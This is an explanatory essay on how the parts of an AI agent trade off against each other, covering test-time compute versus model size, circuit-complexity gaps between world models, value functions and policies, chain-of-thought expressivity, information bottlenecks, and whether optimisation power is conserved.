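Counting arithmetic operations also leaves out the time a chip spends moving data. For each new token, a language model reads stored information about all the earlier ones, so the total data it reads this way grows with the square of the answer's length. In *Kinetics*, Sadhukhan, Chen and colleagues (2025) included data movement in a comparison of models from 0.6 to 32 billion parameters. The smallest model takes up 1.2 gigabytes but needs another 3.5 gigabytes to store 32,000 tokens of reasoning. The largest has over 50 times as many parameters but needs only 8 gigabytes for the same number of tokens. Using a small model for long reasoning therefore saves much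 less computing time than its parameter count suggests.

Sadhukhan and colleagues found that, with memory included, it was better to enlarge the model, up to about 14 billion parameters in one family and 7 billion in another, before adding more reasoning or sampling. Their sampling test counted a problem as solved if any answer was correct, which assumes a perfect evaluator. This assumption should help small models most, because they rely most on repeated attempts, but they still weren't the efficient choice.

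The rate changes again if the user cares about waiting time. In *Faster and Better LLMs via Latency-Aware Test-Time Scaling*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) found that one long chain of reasoning used fewer tokens than a majority vote among several answers. But a computer can generate the answers in parallel, so the vote could reach the same accuracy 1.6 times as fast.

These comparisons mostly vary the size of the model. *FLOP-Efficient Training* (2026) is a closer parallel to Jones's experiment. Researchers at Huawei and the University of Waterloo stopped a language model's training early and gave the unfinished model more computation per question. In the best case, it matched or beat the fully trained model with 92 per cent less training computation, a reduction by a factor of about 12. But the unfinished model needs the extra computation for every question, and after enough questions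 this cancels the saving. As with the Hex agents, stopping early makes most sense for a model that will answer few questions before its developer replaces it.

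## When can the other parts not make up the loss?

A little training replaced a lot of search in Hex, and value functions replaced much of the search depth in MuZero. But sometimes no practical increase in the remaining parts can recover the loss. This can happen when the missing function is too complicated for any network of reasonable size, when the task needs more consecutive steps of computation than the agent can perform, or when too little information about the situation reaches the agent's actions.

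### Simple rules with complicated values

Theorists often measure how complicated a function is by the circuit needed to compute it. A Boolean circuit passes a string of bits through gates that compute AND, OR and NOT. Its size is the number of gates, and its depth is the number of gates on the longest path from input to output, much like the number of layers in a neural network. The class AC⁰ contains the functions that can be computed by circuits of fixed depth whose size grows no faster than some power of the input length.

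Zhu, Huang and Russell (2023) compared world models and value functions by this measure in *On Representation Complexity of Model-Based and Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*. Their simplest example amounts to a puzzle with a row of n lamps. With each action, the agent flips two lamps of its choice, and it receives a reward of 1 at every step where all the lamps are off.

The world model for this puzzle is simple. A circuit can compute each lamp's next state separately by checking whether the agent picked that lamp. It can compute the reward with one NOT gate per lamp and one AND gate.

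The optimal value depends on whether the number of lit lamps is even or odd. Each action changes that number by 2 or leaves it the same, so an agent that starts with an odd number can never turn all the lamps off. A circuit that computes the value therefore also computes parity, the function that distinguishes odd from even. Furst, Saxe and Sipser proved in 1984 that parity is outside AC⁰. A circuit of fixed depth needs exponentially many gates to compute it.

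However, the policy can fully make up for a missing value function in the lamp puzzle. It only has to flip two lit lamps at a time until none are lit, and a small, shallow circuit can find two lit lamps. Extra depth also removes the difficulty. A circuit that combines the lamps in pairs, then the results in pairs, and so on, finds the parity of 1,024 lamps in ten rounds.

Zhu and colleagues proved a similar gap for a large family of environments in which the agent flips bits to match a target pattern. But Feng and Zhong point out in *Rethinking Model-based, Policy-based, and Value-based Reinforcement Learning* (2023) that an ordinary neural network with a fixed number of layers and a moderate width can represent the value functions in that family. Each unit adds up its inputs, which makes counting much easier than it is with AND, OR and NOT gates.

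### An environment built from a logic puzzle

Feng and Zhong then built environments in which the gap should remain for neural networks. One is based on 3-SAT, a puzzle with n clauses such as "A is true, or B is false, or C is true". A solution makes each variable true or false so that every clause holds. The environment works as follows:

1. The state contains the puzzle, a trial setting of the n variables and a step counter.
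2. At the first step, the agent either gives up or decides to try.
3. If it gives up, it waits until the end and receives 0.5.
4. If it tries, it sets the variables one at a time.
5. At the end, it receives 1 if its setting satisfies every clause and 0 if not.

The world model only has to record each choice, advance the counter and check the clauses. A circuit can check all the clauses at once, so the model is in AC⁰. But the right first action depends on whether the puzzle has a solution. That question is NP-complete, which means a fast method for answering it would give a fast method for every problem whose solutions are quick to check. The value of trying is 1 if a solution exists and 0 if not, so it is just as hard to compute.

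If an agent's policy network is too small for this task, a planner with an exact model could in principle take over by trying different settings of the variables. With 50 variables, there are about 10¹⁵ possible settings. Better algorithms avoid most of this work on many puzzles, but no known algorithm is fast on all of them. Planning can therefore require too much computation even when the model gives the planner all the information it needs.

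Shallow planning can replace the value function late in the task but not early, when the difficulty is greatest. Once only ten variables remain, the planner has at most 1,024 settings to check, and at the last step the action value is the reward.

In a second environment, the state describes a logic circuit with n gates, and the agent chooses which gate to evaluate next. It receives a reward once the final gate outputs 1. A good policy is simple, because the agent can pick any unevaluated gate whose inputs are available. The value function is hard, because it has to predict the final output before the gates are evaluated. The agent doesn't need that prediction, because the environment evaluates each gate it chooses and stores the result.

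Feng and Zhong also proved more generally that, if the number of actions is not too large, the optimal policy is never much harder to compute than the optimal action values, because the agent can pick the action with the highest value. Accurate action values can therefore always replace the policy, but the agent can't always get those values from a good policy.

No such rule holds for world models. If an environment has complicated dynamics but never gives a reward, every policy is optimal and every value is zero, so the model is the hardest part to represent. Feng and Zhong suggest that such cases may not be typical. But camera images often contain complicated details that don't affect reward, which is why researchers train value-equivalent models that leave them out.

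### When planning rescues a small network

*On the Expressivity of Neural Networks for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Dong, Luo and Ma, 2019) constructs an environment where planning and network size trade off exactly. The state is a number between 0 and 1, written in binary. Both actions shift its digits one place to the left and drop the digit that crosses the binary point. Action 1 also adds 1 in the Hth place, where H = 1/(1 − γ) is roughly how many steps ahead rewards matter. The reward is the first digit, minus a small penalty for action 1.

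With γ = 0.9, H is 10, so the agent should look at the 11th digit. If it is 0, action 1 turns it into a 1, which will later reach the first place and bring a reward. If it is 1, the agent should choose action 0. The 11th digit alternates between 0 and 1 as the state increases from 0 to 1, so the optimal policy has 2¹¹, or 2,048, pieces, whereas the world model has at most three linear pieces for each action.

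Dong and colleagues proved that any policy of this piecewise kind needs exponentially many pieces in H to earn even 92 per cent of the optimal reward. A network with a fixed number of layers would therefore need an enormous width. But an agent that plans k steps ahead with the model can act optimally with a value function of only

2^(H − k + 1)

pieces. With H = 10 and three steps of planning, 256 pieces are enough. Each further step halves the number of pieces but doubles the number of action sequences, if the planner tries them all. Planning can make up for a small value network here, but the cost grows exponentially with the amount of planning.

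Dong and colleagues generated 1,000 random environments to find out whether such environments are unusual. Each lasted ten steps, and the dynamics of each action had at most four linear pieces. In 8.6 per cent of the environments, the optimal policy had more than 100 pieces. When they made the random dynamics fluctuate more, 68.7 per cent of the optimal policies had more than 1,000 pieces.

On one of these environments, a standard method for learning action values failed to find a near-optimal policy even with 16,384 hidden units and a million episodes. Three steps of planning with a learned model brought the score close to the optimum. The optimal policy has only 765 pieces, and a network of this kind can represent one more piece than it has hidden units, so the network was large enough to represent values that lead to the optimal policy, but the training method failed to find them. Dong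 and colleagues instead attribute the failure to the network's limited ability to represent the values. It was too small to represent the exact action-value function, which has about 40,000 pieces.

### Proofs, conjectures and ordinary tasks

The results differ in what they assume:

| Environment | Simple | Hard | Unproved assumption |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lamp puzzle | Model, policy | Value, for fixed-depth AND/OR/NOT circuits | None |
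| Shifting digits | Model | Policy and value, for fixed-depth networks | None |
| Logic puzzle | Model | Policy and value, for fixed-depth networks | TC⁰ ≠ NP |
| Circuit evaluation | Model, policy | Value, for fixed-depth networks | TC⁰ ≠ P |

TC⁰ is AC⁰ plus gates that output 1 when most of their inputs are 1. P contains the problems that a computer can solve in time that grows no faster than some power of the input length, and NP contains the problems whose solutions it can check that quickly. Most theorists believe both assumptions, but nobody has proved either. The claim that no algorithm solves every logic puzzle quickly depends on the stronger assumption, P ≠ NP.

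Hardness proofs also concern the worst cases. Random 3-SAT puzzles are typically hardest at about 4.3 clauses per variable. Feng and Zhong's puzzles have n clauses and up to n variables. Randomly drawn clauses using all n variables would give only about one clause per variable, so nearly every puzzle would have a solution that a simple algorithm could find. An agent that always tried to solve the puzzle would therefore almost always make the right first move.

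In more realistic tasks, the evidence for a gap is weaker. Zhu and colleagues trained small networks to reproduce the transitions, rewards and action values in five simulated robot tasks, and the errors were largest for the action values. Feng and Zhong found the same in four such tasks, with errors for the policy falling between those for the action values and those for the transitions and rewards. But both teams took their "optimal" action values from trained agents whose value functions were neural networks. The experiments therefore show that these values are harder to fit, but can't show that a network is unable to represent them.

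Dong and colleagues looked for realistic environments whose optimal values a sufficiently large network could not represent, and found none. Four steps of planning greatly improved agents that controlled a simulated humanoid but helped little in simpler tasks. In several harder robot tasks, planning sped up learning but didn't improve the score once the model-free agent had trained for long enough. Designers probably run out of training or computing time well before they reach the limits in these proofs.

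### Steps that have to happen in order

A transformer produces each token with a fixed number of layers, and a longer input gives each layer more to do in parallel without adding layers. Suppose the input lists, for each square of a maze, the square to which a conveyor belt carries the robot, and the task is to find where the robot will be after 500 moves. The obvious method takes 500 look-ups, each of which needs the previous result. A better method works out where two moves lead from every square, then four, then eight, and needs about nine rounds of doubling. With either method, the number of sequential steps grows with the number of moves, while the number of layers stays the same.

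Merrill and Sabharwal (2023) proved in *The Parallelism Tradeoff* that a transformer of fixed depth can compute only functions in TC⁰ in a single pass, if its numerical precision grows no faster than the logarithm of the input length. If TC⁰ ≠ P, no such transformer can do tasks such as evaluating a logic circuit for inputs of every length, however wide its layers are. Voting over many separate passes doesn't help much, because the passes run in parallel and the vote adds only a few layers.

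Written reasoning gets around this limit because each token the model writes becomes input for the next pass. The model can evaluate a circuit by writing down the output of one gate at a time. *Chain of Thought Empowers Transformers to Solve Inherently Serial Problems* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2024) proved that a fixed-depth transformer that writes T steps can solve any problem that a circuit with T gates can solve.

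The gain depends on how many steps the model writes, as Merrill and Sabharwal showed in *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought* (2024). For an input of length n:

- About log n steps add very little.
- About n steps let the model carry out any task that needs only one reading of the input and a fixed amount of memory, such as following which of four rooms a robot is in.
- If the number of steps may grow as any power of n, the model can solve exactly the problems in P.

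The last two results assume a transformer with a slightly modified normalisation step. They also mean that reasoning of moderate length can't solve every logic puzzle of Feng and Zhong's kind unless P = NP.

In 2025, Merrill and Sabharwal refined these results by studying transformers that repeat layers instead of writing tokens. According to *A Little Depth Goes a Long Way*, about log n repetitions are enough for the single-reading tasks and for deciding whether a path connects two points, far fewer than the number of written steps in the earlier proof. Their paper *Exact Expressive Power of Transformers with Padding* considers a transformer that receives extra blank tokens before it answers. The transformer stays within TC⁰ even if the number of blanks grows as a power of n, because the blanks add parallel computation but no sequential steps.

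Blank tokens therefore differ from the thinking steps of a recurrent Sokoban network, where each step starts from the state the previous one produced. A 2026 theorem by Ghugare and colleagues describes a similar limit for policies that master short tasks but fail on longer ones.

All these theorems concern what happens as inputs grow without limit, so a transformer with 80 layers may still have enough depth for every maze its users give it. The positive results also show only that suitable weights exist, and training may not find them.

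### Too little information reaching the actions

A planner may know exactly what to do and still be unable to affect the agent's behaviour. Suppose the agent's actions can carry at most C bits of information about the state. If π(a|s) is the probability of action a in state s, and p(a) is how often the agent takes that action overall, the information is the average of

log₂ [π(a|s) / p(a)].

An agent that acts the same way in every state has π(a|s) = p(a), so its actions carry zero bits. Among policies that stay within the limit, the one with the highest average value has the form

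π(a|s) = p(a) · exp(b · Q(s, a)) / Z(s),

where Z(s) makes the probabilities add up to 1. The number b depends on C. When b is 0, the agent ignores the state and chooses each action at its usual rate. As b grows, it chooses the best action more reliably.

Suppose there are four equally likely states, each with a different right action. The right action has a value of 1 and the others have a value of 0. By symmetry, p(a) is ¼ for every action, and the probability of the right one is e^b / (e^b + 3). This gives:

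| Limit on information | b | Correct choices, at most |
|---|---|---|
| 0 bits | 0 | 25% |
| 0.5 bits | 1.7 | 65% |
| 1 bit | 2.6 | 81% |
| 1.5 bits | 3.6 | 93% |
| 2 bits | unlimited | 100% |

With one bit of information, the agent takes the right action with probability 0.81 and each of the three wrong actions with probability 0.063. The information is then 0.81 × log₂(0.81/0.25) + 0.19 × log₂(0.063/0.25), or about 1 bit.

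No planner upstream of the limit can raise these figures, because processing a signal can't add information about the state. But a planner can help the agent use the bits well. If each state contains a thousand details, the planner can work out the right action and send only that.

A real one-bit connection may do worse than 81 per cent. If the planner has to send a single 0 or 1 before each action, the policy can respond with at most two actions, so it is right in only two of the four states. To reach 81 per cent, the planner would have to encode many decisions together, which is impossible if the agent has to act before it sees the later states. If the full agent scores 100 and this restriction lowers its score to 50, even perfect coding would give a recovered fraction of only (81 − 50)/(100 − 50), or about 0.62.

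The limit applies only if every decision must pass through the bottleneck. Suppose the policy network can pass on just one bit about the state, but the agent uses its output only as a prior for a tree search. If the search has direct access to the state and an exact model, it can try all four actions and find the right one every time. The bottleneck then only slows the search, unless the prior makes the right action so unlikely that the search never tries it.

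OpenAI's robot hand had no such path around a policy without memory, which is why giving memory to the value function hardly helped.

Extra time can also help an agent get around a bottleneck. For example, the four correct actions might be to go to four different rooms, each reached by two left or right turns. One bit per turn is then enough for the robot to reach the correct room every time. This works only if the first turn doesn't commit the robot to a mistake it can't correct.

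### Leaving out the world model

An agent that is competent at enough multi-step goals can't really do without a world model. Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025) proved in *General agents contain world models* that such an agent must encode a predictive model of its environment in its policy, even if its designers gave it no world model.

Their theorem assumes an environment with a finite number of states, at least two actions, and transition probabilities that never change. The agent sees the state completely and can get from any state to any other. Its policy is deterministic and takes a goal as input. A goal can be a sequence of sub-goals, such as "reach the engineer and then the machine", or a choice between several sequences. A goal's depth is the number of sub-goals in its longest sequence. For every goal of depth n or less, the agent's chance of success must be at least 1 − δ times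 the best possible chance.

An outside observer can then estimate the probability P of any transition from the agent's choices, with an error of at most

√[2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ))].

If P = 0.5, δ = 0.1 and n = 51, the error is at most about 0.11. At n = 501, it is at most about 0.03.

The proof obtains the estimate by giving the agent either-or goals. Suppose a door opens with an unknown probability each time the robot pushes it. One goal is to do either of these:

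- Step left first, then make 20 pushes of which at most k open the door.
- Step right first, then make 20 pushes of which more than k open it.

The robot's first step shows which outcome its policy treats as more likely. If the door opens 35 per cent of the time, a perfect agent steps right when k is 6 or less and left when k is 7 or more. From this switch, the observer can estimate that the probability is about 6/20 to 7/20. By repeating the test for other states and actions, the observer can reconstruct the whole transition model.

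Richens and colleagues tested a simpler version of the method on agents in a random environment with 20 states and 5 actions. The agents failed completely at some goals, so they didn't meet the theorem's conditions. The average error of the recovered model still fell as the agents learned to handle deeper goals, at about the rate the theorem predicts.

As Richens and colleagues acknowledge, the theorem proves only that the policy contains the information in this model, not that the agent uses the model to plan. Rare transitions can also be missing from the model. With n = 51 and δ = 0.1, the error for a transition with a probability of 0.01 could be about 0.02, twice the probability itself. If all the goals have to be achieved at the next step, an observer can learn nothing about the transition probabilities, even from an optimal agent.

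The theorem's most demanding assumption is that the agent is competent at many goals. A Sokoban network always has the same goal, so the theorem doesn't apply to it. *World Models in Pieces* (2026) objects that real agents don't perform equally well on all tasks. It therefore ties each guarantee to a single transition and the goals that involve it, so an agent may have an accurate model of one part of its environment and a poor model of another.

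*General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) removes two of the other assumptions. The agent may choose its actions at random, provided δ is below ½, and it may see only part of the state. For deterministic agents that see the full state, the paper also proves that goals with just two alternatives are enough, and that the error then shrinks roughly in proportion to (log n)/n instead of 1/√n.

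Oddly, the extension to partly hidden states applies even to an agent that can't tell any of the states apart, as Cifuentes discusses. This is possible because the goals refer to the true states, and the agent can achieve a goal without knowing it. If the goals referred only to what the agent observes, an optimal agent might not need a model of the hidden states. The proof also lets the agent wander at random without a time limit, so the result might fail if slow success counted for less.

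In the door example, the agent has to compare the probabilities of two outcomes to choose its first step, so the goal is close to a direct question about how often the door opens. It isn't surprising that correct answers to many such questions reveal the probability. But a robot that only has to deliver parcels may never need to distinguish a door that opens 35 per cent of the time from one that opens 40 per cent.

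Part of the disagreement is over what "world model" means. *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents* (2026) notes that people use the term for many different things, and that even a policy can be seen as containing a world model. An agent can be general without a separate component that predicts the next state, but Richens and colleagues have shown that an agent that meets their conditions must have the information needed to make that prediction.

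An engineer who removes the world model from such an agent therefore can't expect to save the capacity the model used, because the policy still has to encode the same transition probabilities to within the theorem's error. The policy may also have to store the results of difficult planning. If the policy network is too small to hold that information, it will fail at some of the goals, however long it trains.

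## Is total optimisation power conserved?

If a general agent's policy has to hold the information from a missing world model, perhaps every agent has a fixed total of "optimisation power" and a restriction on one part only moves the work to another. Nobody seems to have published a proof of such a law, or even a precise statement of it. "Conserved" could mean at least three things:

- The agent performs as well after the restriction as before.
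- Any computation saved in one part has to be spent in another.
- The information needed to choose well has to enter the agent from somewhere.

### Counting bits

Yudkowsky (2008), in *Measuring Optimization Power*, proposed a way to put a number on how far an agent pushes outcomes towards those it prefers. Rank all possible outcomes by the agent's preferences, and count those at least as good as the one it reached. Then

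optimisation power = −log₂ (outcomes at least as good / all possible outcomes).

Suppose there are 1,024 possible outcomes. A policy acting alone reaches the 64th best, so 1/16 of the outcomes are at least as good and the policy scores 4 bits. The same policy with search reaches the 4th best, so the fraction is 1/256 and the score is 8 bits.

In an idealised case, these bits do seem to move from one part of the agent to another. Suppose there are 1,024 possible outcomes, and the search draws them at random until it finds one of the best four. If the policy limits the draws to the best 64 outcomes, the search needs 16 draws on average. Without the policy, it needs 256 on average, which takes 16 times the computation. The agent achieves at least 8 bits of optimisation in both cases, but without the policy the search has to supply all of them.

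The contributions of real parts may not simply add up. Suppose another agent scores 4 bits with its policy alone, 5 with its search alone and 8 with both. Search adds 4 bits to the policy, but the policy adds only 3 to the search. Because the two overlap, there is no single way to divide the 8 bits between them.

### Problems with the measure

The score depends on how finely one divides the outcomes. Suppose each of the best four outcomes comes in four versions that differ only in the colour of a lamp, which doesn't matter to the agent. There are now 1,036 outcomes. The policy's score falls from 4 bits to 3.8, and the score with search falls from 8 to 6.0. The search's contribution therefore drops from 4 bits to 2.2, although the agent behaves exactly as before.

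Weighting the outcomes by probability can fix this. *Towards Measures of Optimisation* (2023) uses a default distribution, which gives the chance of each outcome if the agent doesn't act. A score of eight bits then means that the default chance of doing at least as well was 1 in 256. But someone has to choose the default. It could come from random actions, an untrained network or the same agent without its planner, and each choice gives a different total. In the comments on *Towards Measures of Optimisation*, one reader argues that finding the right default is essentially the whole problem. The reader also imagines two buttons, one that brings about the best possible world and one that delivers a taco. Pressing the first scores far more bits, although both are equally easy to press.

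The measure also doesn't reflect how much better one outcome is than another. If the best 64 outcomes differ in reward by less than 1 per cent, the 4 bits that search adds bring very little extra reward. An agent can even gain bits while its average reward falls. Suppose three outcomes are equally likely by default and have rewards of 0, 0.9 and 1. An agent that always gets 0.9 scores 0.58 bits. An agent that gets 1 half the time and 0 otherwise averages 0.79 bits, but its average reward is 0.5.

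*Towards Measures of Optimisation* considers two ways to take the size of rewards into account. The first weights each outcome by how much better it is than the worst, so outcomes that never happen can change the score. With four equally likely outcomes worth 0, 1, 2 and 3, reaching the best scores 1 bit. Adding an impossible outcome worth −997 raises that score to 2 bits. The second, based on work by John Wentworth, converts rewards into probabilities. Its bits are just units of reward, so doubling every reward doubles the optimisation power.

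In *Measuring Goal-Directedness*, MacDermott et al. (2024) defined a measure that builds on a method for inferring goals from behaviour. They proved that the measure has several desirable properties and tested it in small experiments. Yudkowsky expected that nobody would be able to calculate exact optimisation power for most real problems, and offered it as an ideal to compare practical methods against.

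### Keeping the same performance

Performance generally changes after a restriction. MuZero lost about a tenth of its median score when it played without search, and in the example with four states, a policy limited to one bit could not exceed 81 per cent accuracy with any planner. Performance can also improve, as it did in Minipacman when MuZero used search only to gather data.

The score can also stay the same without the other parts making up for the restriction. With 1,024 outcomes, no agent can score more than 10 bits. If an agent has more capacity than it needs to reach the best outcome, it can lose the excess and still score 10 bits.

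### Saving computation

The number of bits an agent achieves doesn't show how much computation it used. One commenter on Yudkowsky's post objected that the measure leaves out the number of trials. In *How to measure optimisation power* (2012), a later online discussion, another participant replied that it already accounts implicitly for the resources used. This is true in that an agent that runs out of time will reach a poor outcome. But two chess programs that reach equally good outcomes get the same score even if one uses a thousand times as much computation.

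A fixed total of computation is also hard to reconcile with training, because an agent can use the results of training in any number of decisions. Yudkowsky makes a similar point about the chess computer Deep Blue. Its programmers had to create it only once, but it had to search for good moves in every game. The total therefore depends on how many decisions the agent makes, as it did for the Hex agents.

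Training and search also don't replace each other one for one. In Hex, agents of equal strength lie on the curve S · T^1.18 = constant, where T is training compute and S is search compute per move. Over n moves, the total cost is T + nS, which is lowest when

T = 1.18 · nS.

At that point, training takes about 54 per cent of the total compute. If the curve holds far enough in both directions, an agent that plays equally well with ten times as much training uses 5.4 times as much compute overall, and one with a tenth as much training uses 7 times as much. The total would be the same for all three only if each operation of training replaced exactly one operation of search.

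Some searches also waste computation. Wolpert and Macready (1997), in *No Free Lunch Theorems for Optimization*, point out that many search algorithms return to solutions they have already evaluated. If 40 of a search's 100 evaluations are repeats, storing past results makes those 40 unnecessary, and looking up a result usually takes much less computation than recalculating it. Proofs about circuits show that some tasks need a minimum amount of computation, but an agent can use far more than the minimum, so reducing computation in one part doesn't have to increase it in another.

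### Where the information comes from

The claim about information is the easiest to defend. Suppose a maze's exit is equally likely to be on the left or the right. A robot needs one bit of information about the exit to turn the correct way every time. Its designer could build this in, the robot could learn it in training, or it could read a sign at the fork. Without any of these, a robot with a planner can't do better than guessing.

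The data-processing inequality makes this precise. Let X be the position of the exit, Y everything the agent has received from its designer, its training and its observations, and Z its action. If X can affect Z only through Y, then

I(X; Z) ≤ I(X; Y),

where I is mutual information, the average number of bits that one quantity reveals about another. Planning and replay work on what the agent already has, so they can't add information about the exit. If the only clue is a sign that points the right way 75 per cent of the time, it supplies about 0.19 bits, and the robot can't be right more than 75 per cent of the time, however long it plans.

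The inequality applies only if Y includes every source of information. A robot that goes back to look at the maze again gets new information, and so does a planner that uses an exact simulator the designer didn't count as part of the agent.

The inequality sets only an upper limit, so it doesn't imply that information is conserved. A robot can ignore the sign and lose all the information in it. The limit also doesn't account for how hard information is to use. The rules of chess determine the best move in every position, so a program that has the rules has all the information it needs, but working out the best move can still take more computation than is feasible.

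The amounts of information in different parts of an agent don't have to add up to the total. If the policy and the memory both store which side the exit is on, each holds one bit, but together they hold only one. In another agent, the memory might hold the colour of a sign while the policy holds a randomly chosen code that matches colours to sides. Neither reveals anything about the exit by itself, but together they provide one bit.

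An agent can also use the same information many times. Suppose a robot has to solve 1,000 mazes with one fork each, and the exit is on the same side in all of them. Only one of the 2¹⁰⁰⁰ possible sequences of turns reaches every exit, so a robot that follows it scores 1,000 bits of optimisation power. A robot that always turns left without knowing the side scores 1,000 bits half the time and 0 otherwise, an average of 500. Knowing the side, which is one bit of information, therefore adds an average of 500 bits of optimisation power.

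A stricter exchange rate does exist for a different quantity. In *Information-Theoretic Limits of Control* (1999), Touchette and Lloyd studied how far a controller can reduce a system's entropy, which is the uncertainty about its state in bits. They proved that

ΔH_closed ≤ ΔH_open + I(X; C).

ΔH_closed is the entropy reduction achieved by a controller that measures the system, ΔH_open is the largest reduction possible without measuring it, and I(X; C) is the information the controller has about the system's initial state. Each bit the controller gathers can therefore improve the reduction by at most one bit. Their later paper, *Information-theoretic approach to the study of control systems*, calls a controller optimal in terms of information if each bit it gathers improves the reduction by exactly one bit. *Proof Explained*, a guide to the theorem, concludes that a policy must have information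 about its environment if it reduces entropy by more than any blind policy could.

But an agent can reduce uncertainty about the outcome without making the outcome better. In the example of the 1,000 mazes, a robot that turns left 500 times and right 500 times always reaches exactly 500 exits, so its score is certain even though it never learned which side the exits were on. A robot that knows the side always reaches all 1,000.

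The 1999 paper also describes a limit that is closer to physical conservation. If the controller starts with no information about the system, the system's entropy can fall only if the entropy of the controller and its surroundings rises by at least as much. This limit applies to physical processes and doesn't determine how well an agent will play after someone shrinks its policy.

### The no-free-lunch theorems

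The no-free-lunch theorems of Wolpert and Macready do describe a conserved total, which is a search algorithm's performance summed over all possible problems. Suppose there are three boxes, each either empty or holding a prize, so there are eight possible problems. A search may open two boxes and succeeds if it finds at least one prize. Search A opens boxes 1 and 2. Search B opens box 1, then opens box 2 if it found a prize and box 3 if it didn't. A fails only when boxes 1 and 2 are both empty, and B fails only when boxes 1 and 3 are both empty, so each succeeds on six of the eight problems. Only A succeeds when the sole prize is in box 2, and only B succeeds when it is in box 3.

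The general theorem covers any finite set of possible solutions and values. For any two algorithms a₁ and a₂,

Σ_f P(d | f, m, a₁) = Σ_f P(d | f, m, a₂),

where f is a problem, m is the number of different solutions that the algorithm evaluates, and d is the series of values it finds. The sums cover every possible problem. If an algorithm does better than another on some problems, it must do worse by the same total amount on the rest. Even an algorithm that always moves towards worse solutions does as well on average as one that moves towards better ones.

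The algorithms' success rates differ once some problems are more likely than others. Suppose the problem with a prize only in box 2 has a probability of 0.3, and the other seven have a probability of 0.1 each. A then succeeds 80 per cent of the time and B 60 per cent. Wolpert (2020), in *What is important about the No Free Lunch theorems?*, describes this as a question of how well an algorithm is aligned with the distribution of problems. He stresses that the theorems don't claim all problems are equally likely in reality. But a designer who knows only that some problems are more likely has no reason to prefer A without at least some evidence about which ones they are.

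The theorem also holds for some smaller sets of problems. Igel and Toussaint, in *Recent Results on No-Free-Lunch Theorems for Optimization*, give the exact condition for a finite set of equally likely problems. Shuffling which solution has which value, in any problem in the set, must always produce a problem that is also in the set. Igel and Toussaint consider this unlikely for the kinds of problems people want to solve. A set of ordinary mazes fails the condition if the values are distances to the exit, because shuffling them would usually put squares near the exit next to squares far from it.

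*No-Free-Lunch Theorems in the continuum* (2014) concludes that there are no no-free-lunch theorems for functions of real numbers, except in a few extreme cases. Wolpert says some algorithms also have a general advantage in co-evolution, citing *Coevolutionary Free Lunches*, his earlier work with Macready. That work uses a broader framework that includes bandit problems, in which an agent repeatedly chooses between options with unknown rewards.

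The theorem doesn't apply to one agent in one environment because that environment is only one term in the sum. If a Go program loses its policy prior and plays worse, the theorem implies that the change would help on some other problems. Those problems may be meaningless and never given to the program, and doing better on them wouldn't help it play Go. Wolpert and Macready also leave running time out of their analysis, so their theorem can't show that computation saved in one part must go into another.

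Where the theorem does apply, a search with a trained policy prior does no better on average over all problems than one that picks solutions at random. Removing the prior therefore doesn't reduce average performance, so there is no loss for the other parts to make up, and the recovered fraction is undefined.

### An open conjecture

The Hex curve comes closest to a conservation law for the parts of an agent. But any curve of equal performance keeps some function of the two resources constant, so finding one is not evidence of a law. A law would have to predict the curve for agents and games that nobody has measured, and the Hex exchange rate isn't reliable even for a single Hex network.

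The idea that an agent's parts share a fixed total of optimisation power is therefore at most an open conjecture. It would need to specify the outcomes, the default distribution and which resources count. It would also have to exclude cases where too little information reaches the actions or the remaining parts can't do the necessary computation, because shifting optimisation between parts can't restore performance in those cases.

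In one testable version of the conjecture, each part contributes a number of bits of optimisation power that depends only on its own resources. If shrinking the policy removes 2 bits and shortening the search removes 3, then doing both should remove 5. Parts that duplicate each other would fail this test. The conjecture would then need a rule for overlap, and researchers would have to state the rule before taking the measurements for it to count as a prediction.
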